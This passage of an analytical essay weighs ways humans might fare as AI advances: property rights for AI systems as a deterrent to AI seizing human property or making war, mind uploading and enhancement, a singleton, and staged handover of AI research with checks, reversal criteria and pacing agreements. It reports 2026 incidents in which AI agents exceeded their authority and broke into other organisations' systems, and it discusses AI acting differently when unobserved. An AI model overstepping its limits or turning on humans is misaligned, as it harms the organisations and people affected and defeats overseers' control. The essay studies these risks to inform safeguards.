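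The fear of becoming obsolete is probably weaker than Assadi assumes. An AI lineage could pass its property on to each new model in the family, much as a company keeps its assets when it replaces its staff. If the new model keeps the old one's goals, the lineage need never become obsolete.

### Could AI systems single out humans?

People kill pigs without worrying that AI systems will follow their example, and Filan asks why AI systems would be more careful with humans. Assadi replies that humans, unlike pigs, can understand and respect a system of property. Most people have also never considered that something more powerful might one day judge them by how they treat animals, but AI systems would know from the start that they would have successors.

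He also compares humans to an ice cream seller on a beach. The seller doesn't understand how Amazon organises its business, but Amazon doesn't take his property. Filan doubts that this comparison is enough, because AI systems might develop a way of cooperating that is as far beyond people as language is beyond pigs. The seller can also vote and call the police, which gives him some protection that doesn't depend on Amazon's interests.

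Denying AI systems rights could itself divide them from humans. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killings of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when the new ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained. AI systems that owned property and worked alongside people would have less reason to see all humans as enemies. This is a good argument against treating AI systems as a single hostile class, but it doesn't show that they would keep protecting humans who were no longer useful to them.

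### Pensioners and princes

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people who keep an income after they stop producing. Workers have a reason to protect them because workers expect to grow old too. An AI system will never become human, so it has less reason to identify with retired humans. Assadi doesn't want to rely much on the comparison, since people have special norms about the old. Even pensioners aren't completely safe. Greece cut pensions several times after 2010, during its debt crisis.

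India's princes may be a closer comparison. The British conquered India without taking everything its rulers owned, and Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. After independence, the princes gave up power in return for yearly payments that the new constitution guaranteed. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971, but many families kept palaces and land. This suggests retired humans might be safer with property they hold themselves than with a promise of income.

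### Minorities who traded with their neighbours

Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other for centuries have less religious violence today. Jha's explanation is that Muslim traders offered access to overseas markets that Hindus couldn't easily copy or seize. This supports the argument that trade can protect a minority, but it doesn't suggest that trade would protect people who have no such service to sell.

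An experiment in Israel is more encouraging for people who live off income from property. Jha and a colleague gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and they were then more likely to vote for peace. AI systems with investments that would lose value in a war might similarly become more cautious, even if human labour were worthless to them.

The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants from families that had converted from Judaism, and confiscated their assets. Many people had hidden their faith, so outsiders couldn't tell whom the Inquisition would arrest. Anyone who had lent money to a merchant could lose it if the merchant went to prison. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, as Assadi would predict.

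In other cases everyone could see who the target was. In 1942 the United States government began sending about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, to camps. Many lost their farms and shops or sold them for a fraction of their value. Other Americans kept investing, and the wartime economy boomed. The line between humans and AI systems could be just as easy to see, so the premise that AI systems can't safely single out humans is the weakest of the three.

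### Peoples who lost their land despite treaties

Trade and treaties did not protect the Cherokee from removal. By the 1820s, many Cherokee families lived by settled farming, and the nation had a written constitution and its own newspaper. It had signed treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The army still forced the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died.

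Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake for the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars with them got worse. That may be true of the country as a whole, but the settlers who got the land suffered little of the damage, and their own titles remained secure. Expropriation can therefore benefit those who carry it out even if it makes their society worse off.

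He thinks the British colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. Colonists killed many of the Aboriginal people and removed most of the survivors, and in his account there was no authority to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a separate and much more powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly. He expects them to be safer if many kinds of AI system develop gradually within firms and markets that include people. This is reasonable, although the Cherokee lost their land after living alongside settlers for generations.

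### If AI systems lawfully came to own nearly everything

Even if property rights for AI systems prevented a war, they could make the economic competition worse. Humans could lose most of what they own by selling it. AI systems could buy up land and energy, which is how the human population shrinks in Korinek's model.

A compromise would be to let AI systems own money, computers and patents but not farmland or water. They would still have property to lose. However, this could increase the temptation to seize land, since an AI system that needed it couldn't buy it.

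Humans also become a less tempting target as their share of capital shrinks. If humans own 1.5 per cent of all capital, AI systems can increase their own wealth by only about 1.5 per cent by taking it. If the resulting loss of confidence in property rights reduced the value of all property by 2 per cent, AI owners as a group would be worse off. But a single AI system that took the best land might, like the settlers, keep the whole gain while others bore most of the loss.

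### Limits on the rights

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without limit or keep their affairs private. Unlimited copying could give AI systems a majority almost overnight. Privacy would let them hide new abilities, and wars are more likely when two sides misjudge each other's strength. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote.

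AI systems would also have duties. They could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could bring, even if the violation hadn't yet harmed anyone. Owning property makes such penalties possible because it gives the systems something to lose. But these duties don't limit how much they may own, so governments would need a separate cap or tax to stop AI systems from slowly buying up the economy.

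Another disagreement is about when the rights should begin. Salib and Goldstein would grant them as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit, before those systems become dangerous. War would remain possible even with these rights, because each side has a reason to attack if it expects the other to. Granting the rights early would show that humans prefer to trade, because they would be giving up some of the work they could have taken for free.

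The article argues that granting property rights too early carries little danger, because people would probably withdraw them after a failed AI uprising. But slow, lawful buying by AI systems might never cause such alarm. AI systems would also have less reason to trust rights that humans could easily take back. Assadi would wait until AI systems' goals are fairly consistent across situations. In the AXRP interview, he says that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, didn't qualify.

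### Who would build AI systems that keep their wages?

Training an advanced AI system is expensive, and a company may not want to pay for it if the system can keep everything it earns. Filan therefore asks whether the proposal is a disguised pause on AI development. Assadi accepts that it would work as a pause if alignment turned out to be hard. Otherwise, companies would train systems that willingly paid them back, so the rights would reward companies for solving alignment.

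Filan objects that a company able to do this could train its systems not to harm people, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi replies that the values of AI systems may drift over many generations, so alignment might protect people at first and property rights later. For that to work, the rights would have to be in place before the drift became dangerous.

Assadi also suggests a compromise in which the company that builds an AI system keeps a share of its earnings, or the government taxes them. But the more humans take, the less the system loses by attacking them. In the earlier illustration, trade is worth 20 to the AI system and seizure is worth 15, so humans can take up to a quarter of its gains from trade without making an attack worthwhile. Once the value of trade falls from 1 to 0.75 a period, taking any share would make an attack worthwhile.

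## Merging with machines: enhancement and mind uploading

Pensions, property and trade all leave people as they are while machines improve. Another proposal is to change the people. If humans became as capable as machines and as cheap to maintain, they could go on earning a living and defending themselves without relying on anyone's goodwill. They could become more like machines in three ways:

1. They can use tools that extend what they do, such as a search engine or an AI assistant.
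2. They can enhance the body or brain itself with drugs, gene editing or implants.
3. They can upload, which means running an emulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. Hanson's ems are uploads.

Tools are the easiest enhancement to get, but they don't make the person using them think any faster. *Superintelligence 17*, a discussion page for readers of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that smart machines will always complement people and that those who work well with the machines will earn much more. Chess suggests that this complementarity is temporary. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today's programs are so far ahead that a human partner mostly adds mistakes. A bookkeeper with an AI assistant will be in the same position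 once her corrections no longer improve the assistant's work.

### What is possible in 2026

Neither brain implants nor gene editing makes a healthy person think better. Brain implants so far mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In a trial reported in 2024, electrodes in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease let a computer turn his attempts at speech into words with about 97 per cent accuracy. He managed about 32 words a minute, which was life-changing for him but slower than most people talk or type. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare disease with a gene-editing drug made for him alone.

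Uploading is much further away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one.

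To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its connections (a connectome) and a computer model that combines the two. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Mapping also destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices that are often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices under a microscope.

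In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on a 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to a simulated body.

The map behind that model covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts between them. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it. The modellers had to fill such gaps with assumptions. For example, nobody can measure every neuron's firing threshold, so they gave all the neurons the same one.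 Even so, when they switch on the model's sugar sensors, activity spreads to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers immediately used it to play Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several such stunts and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most did not run the full path from the senses to movement, and the fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on one song and hardly used what it saw.

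Eon plans to emulate a mouse, with its 70 million neurons, within two years, which looks very optimistic. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least 7 billion dollars in proofreading alone. Its author thinks that newer methods could do it in about five years for 100 million dollars, and that a human brain may run on a computer within a few decades. At the newer methods' cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about 120 billion dollars. The price would probably fall a long way before anyone tried, but a map is only part of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

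### Would the upload be the same person?

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought the details would matter less than people feared. His *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) begins with organs that doctors can already replace, such as the heart, which he calls a clever pump. Replacing a whole brain would not work, because the person would lose the knowledge and processes that make up her identity. But the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so if surgeons replaced one worn-out part, the rest could retrain it.

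Minsky also argued that engineers wouldn't have to copy every molecule. Each system in the brain has evolved to be unaffected by most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on, so a replacement only needs to have the same important effects on its neighbours. If engineers kept replacing parts this way, eventually nothing of the original brain would be left, but there would be no point at which one person died and another took her place. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, likewise expected that it would probably be possible to preserve a person while replacing every part of her body and brain.

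The main objection is that an emulation would be only a copy of the person. Suppose a scanner could read the bookkeeper's brain without harming it and start an emulation next door. There would then be two people with her memories, and nobody would tell the original that she could now die without losing anything. The emulation would be no different if the scan had killed her, so it is hard to see why her death should turn the copy into her. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, answer that strict identity doesn't matter as long as someone carries on her memories and character.

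Minsky's case is fairly persuasive because gradual replacement avoids having two candidates for being the original person at once. But his argument gives the least support to today's mapping methods, which destroy the brain before the model is built. Moravec was untroubled by copies. He suggested that voters might let one version of a person stay on Earth, altered to prefer staying, while a bolder version left for space.

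Copying also matters for competition, because the emulation's wages don't go to the original person. If a bookkeeper's upload takes her job, she still has to buy food, and she now has to compete with an upload that knows everything she knows.

### Enhancement for those who can pay

Korinek and Stiglitz consider what happens if people can buy intelligence. Differences in intelligence among humans are now fairly small compared with the gap between humans and the next-closest species. If intelligence came to depend on ability to pay, the wealthiest people could become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else. They would also have to keep buying more, or other wealthy people could overtake them.

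Anyone who couldn't afford the latest enhancements would have to make do with those in the public domain. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gap to widen if innovation speeds up, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose each enhancement becomes free after 20 years, the usual length of a patent. If the productivity of the newest version doubles every ten years, people who pay are four times as productive as people who wait. If it doubles every two years, they are about 1,000 times as productive.

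In this example, the people who wait improve just as fast, only later. At first their loss is only relative, and they may be much better off than their grandparents. The loss becomes absolute if enhanced buyers bid up the prices of land and energy beyond what those who waited can afford, as AI systems do in the Malthusian race. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore conclude that sufficiently enhanced humans would in effect be a separate species of artificially intelligent agents. In an interview with the Darden School of Business, Korinek said he expects ordinary people to lose out whether they compete with enhanced humans or autonomous machines.

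Governments could narrow the gap by paying for enhancement, as many do for health care. Korinek and Stiglitz expect countries to make different choices. Health care is a mixed precedent, since people in the richest countries live up to two thirds longer than people in the least developed ones. Cheap enhancements might spread as quickly as mobile phones did, but brain surgery would probably spread more slowly.

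Even with equal access, people could be pressured into enhancement. Once most applicants for a job have an implant, someone who doesn't want one can refuse only by giving up the job. Cyclists faced the same choice when doping was widespread, and those who stayed clean lost races. Korinek and Stiglitz note that sport regulates performance-enhancing drugs strictly and other fields don't. If people had to merge with machines to make a living, the transition would fail the first test of a graceful handover, because they could not really have refused it.

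### What competition could do to uploaded minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could destroy what people value even if everyone could upload their minds, and he describes two ways this might happen.

In one scenario, uploads gradually outsource their own mental abilities. An upload that needs to do its accounts could rent an arithmetic module instead of using its own slower abilities, then rent modules for language and for decisions about its life. Each replacement makes it more efficient, and uploads that refuse fall behind. In the end there may be only optimised modules trading with one another, in an economy that could be enormously productive without containing anyone who is conscious.

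In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything except work. Humour, music, games and friendship take time. Bostrom suggests that evolution may have favoured some of these activities because they are hard to fake, so they show others that a person is healthy, clever or rich. If uploads could prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, those that kept up such activities would be wasting resources.

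How soon this would matter depends on how fast the uploads multiply. Suppose that 99 per cent of uploads spend a tenth of their time on play, so that their numbers grow a tenth more slowly than those of the 1 per cent who only work. If the workers' numbers grow by 3 per cent a year, they take nearly 1,600 years to become half the population. If their numbers double every month, as Hanson's em economy does, they take five and a half years.

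The playful uploads in this example are still growing in number when they become a minority, so their loss is only relative until something fixed, such as energy, limits the total. Expanding into space would only postpone that limit. One commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out that the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that. Uploads that securely owned their computers and energy could still survive as a minority, much as humans with enough land can in Korinek's model. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about which minds would become most common than as proof that all others would vanish.

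### Traits that might remain useful

Valued traits might also survive because they benefit those who have them. Moravec expected humans who had turned themselves into machines, whom he called "Exes", to remain decent. A person can keep up relationships with about 200 others, but a superintelligent mind could remember how billions of others had behaved. Cheats would struggle to find partners for joint ventures, and since Exes might live for ever, a bad reputation could last a very long time.

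This is a good reason to expect honesty among equals who need one another. It gives a powerful Ex much less reason to be kind to someone with nothing to offer, and it doesn't protect music at all. Moravec did not promise that it would. He expected Exes to keep a core of rarely changed principles, but he also expected Darwinian selection to slowly determine which ones survived.

Several readers in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion doubt that auditing could replace art and display. One asks why men don't already woo women with an accountant's certificate of their wealth and fitness. Others answer that the first man to try it would look odd, and that an expensive taste in art shows culture and social skill as well as money. Another objects that treating art as a signal misses why people value it.

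They are probably right about people. But an upload could be inspected in ways that no suitor can, and designers could remove its pleasure in music if that made it work harder. No one knows whether they could remove consciousness without making the upload less capable. If consciousness turned out to be necessary for flexible thinking, selection would preserve it, though perhaps in minds that enjoyed very little.

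### A singleton as the remedy

Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop such an evolution, by changing what gives an advantage. In the example, a tax that slowed the growth of the pure workers by a tenth would remove their advantage. But if half the world refused to impose the tax, the workers there would keep outgrowing everyone else, and the half that imposed it would shrink in importance.

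This is why he turns to a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that the agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code whose followers favour one another so strongly that everyone else has a reason to adopt it. People living under a singleton could still pursue very different goals, as people do in a liberal democracy.

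The definition of a singleton is so broad that the remedy is less drastic than it sounds. Bostrom says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, so the claim that only a singleton could reliably solve this problem is close to true by definition. An international agreement that every power had to obey might come close to qualifying.

Bostrom himself sets out the serious dangers of a singleton. A badly governed country today loses people to its neighbours, can copy better policies and may eventually fall behind or face intervention. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance and control over minds, it might last for ever. Trying to create one by force could start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

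A singleton would also have to decide which traits deserve protection. A world government founded in 1800 might well have protected religious orthodoxy and the obedience of wives. A singleton's mistakes would be especially hard to correct if it controlled which minds could multiply. If growth is slow, as in the 1,600-year case, people would do better to keep several independent societies and wait until they understand the problem. The case for acting early depends on extremely fast growth, which would also leave little time to design the institution well.

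### Competition among former humans

Moravec proposed a compromise for Earth. People could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits, but anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up police protection, a subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money for a home in space. He feared that a complete ban would lead to secret conversions and ugly confrontations, and that transformed humans might trample the planet if there were no restrictions.

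The arrangement might protect for a while the people who stayed, but the emigrants would join the competition in space, where Moravec expected the strong to eat those that fell behind. His compromise also conflicts with Bostrom's remedy. A world government doesn't count as a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach, and exile would fill those colonies with the people most eager to expand.

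Uploads who stayed on Earth as citizens would strain its politics. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* lists three common beliefs: everyone should have the vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. A society can uphold all three as long as children take 18 years to reach voting age. But if copying an upload costs $1,000, an upload with a million dollars can add 1,000 voters before polling day. Limits on copying would prevent this, though countries that imposed them might fall behind those that didn't.

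Merging can help an individual avoid losing to machines, at least for a time. But everyone who merges becomes another competitor for those who haven't, so for humanity as a whole, merging mostly moves the competition to within humanity. Even people who merge may not stay ahead of AI systems. An upload has to run a brain that evolved for hunting, gathering and raising children, whereas engineers can build an accounting system that does nothing but accounts. A single graphics processor drawing up to 700 watts can now run a model of an insect's nervous system. A human brain needs only about 20 watts, so the first human uploads would probably cost far more to maintain than the people they came from.

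Minsky preferred not to think in terms of "us" and "them", and called the robots our children. Yet in the same essay he warned that people must keep control over anything that might be able to reproduce itself, including "ourselves".

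## Handing over roles in stages: pace, checks and coordination

Minsky's warning already applies to AI research, where AI systems help to build their successors. If people hand over such a role all at once, they find out whether machines can be trusted with it only when it may be too late to take it back. Handing it over in stages lets them stop or turn back after each one. This makes it easier to meet the agreement and security tests of a graceful handover.

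Consider the job of directing research at an AI company, which means deciding which experiments get computing time and which results go into the next model. An AI system could take it over in four stages:

1. It advises. The system suggests experiments, and people choose among them.
2. It acts with approval. The system plans an experiment and runs it once a person agrees.
3. It acts under review. The system runs experiments without asking, and people check them afterwards.
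4. It decides. The system sets the research priorities, and people no longer check its choices.

Each stage needs evidence to justify it and a clear reason for going back.

| Stage | Evidence that should allow it | What should reverse it | Skills people must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | In blind comparisons, its ideas work about as often as those of experienced researchers | Its advice gets worse, or it leaves out results that matter | Thinking of good experiments |
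| Acts with approval | People who followed its advice got good results and understood its plans | Reviewers approve plans that contain obvious mistakes | Reading code and finding flaws in a plan |
| Acts under review | Reviewers rarely have to change its plans, and a bad experiment can't do lasting harm before someone checks it | It exceeds its authority, or produces more work than people can check | Investigating and undoing what it did |
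| Decides | It has a long record under review, outsiders can confirm what it is aiming for, and people have practised taking the job back | Its priorities drift from the agreed ones, or nobody can explain them | Running the whole research programme without it |

Reviewers can test themselves by planting mistakes in some of the plans. If they miss many, their approval has become a formality, and the company has reached the third stage without deciding to.

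A clean record can be weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system makes n decisions without a serious error, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean decisions, the true rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean decisions. If reviewers can properly check 20 a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months. Companies now release new models more often than that, and the old model's record doesn't automatically carry over to the new one. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

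No number of good experiments can justify the fourth stage, because they show only that a system is competent, and people also need to know what it would aim for on its own. Developers call it recursive self-improvement when AI improves its successors, and in the full version no human takes part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that the company doesn't yet know how to reach the full version safely.

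Skills can disappear well before that. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen because coding agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but new researchers probably also learned how the systems work at these sessions. Constant use of autopilots could similarly erode the skills pilots need in an emergency, so in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. AI companies could likewise hold regular exercises in which researchers work without their agents.

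### How much of AI research machines do now

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Since the figure counts running time, an agent that works for eight hours and fails presumably adds as much as one that succeeds.

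Over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. On this evidence, agents carry out many individual tasks at the second or third stage, but directing research has barely moved beyond the first.

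Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", a label that includes work done under human supervision. In a September post about the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the ratings need an outside check.

Claude also writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose writing code takes 80 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 3.6 times faster,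 and even instant writing would make it only five times faster. Any further gain has to come from faster review, so a company has a strong commercial reason to move to the third stage, whether or not the evidence supports it.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

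The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details could show others how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

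Staff surveys are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Bottlenecks such as code review may explain some of the difference, but people are also bad at estimating how much a tool helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey when it assessed the risks of automated research.

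Companies may also reach a new stage before they notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

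### Why the pace matters

A company can give an AI system more authority in an afternoon, but training inspectors or passing a law takes years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Capital also adjusts slowly, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages collapse when automation advances faster than capital can adjust.

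AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a country or the world. Pacing doesn't have to mean stopping, but a developer who waits alone may lose ground. Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, can each wait for better safety evidence or go ahead, with invented payoffs that combine profit and safety.

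| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8 each | A 2, B 10 |
| A goes ahead | A 10, B 2 | 4 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI systems. Both developers go ahead and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited.

Verification changes the calculation. Suppose the developers agree to wait, and B has a probability q of catching A cheating early enough to go ahead as well. By cheating, A can then expect

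$$10(1-q) + 4q = 10 - 6q$$

This is less than 8 if q is above one third. Inspection can therefore be imperfect, but it has to be quick, because A keeps the 10 if B finds out only after A has won the race.

Verification doesn't make either developer wait first, though. If developer A expects developer B to go ahead regardless, A does better by going ahead too. They need a way to start waiting at the same time, such as a law that applies to both.

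Inspectors also have to measure computing across all models, not only the restricted one. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent within a week. But researchers moved much of it to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Total computing in the work OpenAI analysed therefore hardly changed, though an inspector who looked only at Astra would have seen a drastic slowdown.

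### What developers and governments tried in 2026

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

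That summer, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authority and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic halted some outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after further incidents. These pauses show that developers can reverse a handover, but the developers acted only after something had gone wrong.

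Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to provide useful evidence about the dangers. He proposed three steps:

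1. Companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry control the pace of AI together.
3. The United States coordinates with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Elon Musk endorsed the essay without making the same promise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay and linked it to his proposal for an industry body that would test new models and could coordinate a slowdown.

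Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them would have trouble detecting a breach of a pacing agreement.

Governments have done less. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks on AI. A few days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that courts cannot enforce.

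On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and block models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards. Anthropic took several steps on its own:

- It delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
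- It will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

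By early December, the commitments looked like this:

| Commitment | Who made it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies themselves |
| Controls and auditors under the White House accord | Six companies | Nobody, though the government can apply pressure |
| Incident channel and talks | The United States and China | The two governments |
| Delayed pretraining and a 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |

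Anthropic's latest steps have drawn criticism from both directions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to start or when it actually starts. Anthropic had also disclosed the training delay to investors in October, before its initial public offering. The author still believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Smaller experiments have continued in the meantime and will make up for part of the lost time.

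Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and AI reaching the level he fears, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the year or two he asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time.

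Other developers have not slowed down with it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The same article quotes a Google employee who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### The case against slowing down

Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-supported Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best ones. In Public Radio East's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that if everyone stopped now, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to a slowdown that companies arrange privately, because it would favour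 those that already have the most computing power and customers.

This objection is strong against a freeze that applies to everyone. It is weaker against waiting periods that apply only at the frontier, since a developer six months behind could use them to catch up. But the cost of complying might keep small companies from reaching the frontier.

A private agreement may also be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat a promise among competitors to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act can prohibit. A law that protects joint research offers only partial protection. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of making such an agreement. Legislation could remove this obstacle, which is another reason to prefer it to private pledges.

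Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, distrusts legislation too. He complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects big companies with plenty of lawyers to end up writing the rules. His point about officials applies to any regulator, and the danger would be greatest if one agency could both set the pace and decide who was exempt. Courts and public reports could limit that agency's power, but would also slow it down.

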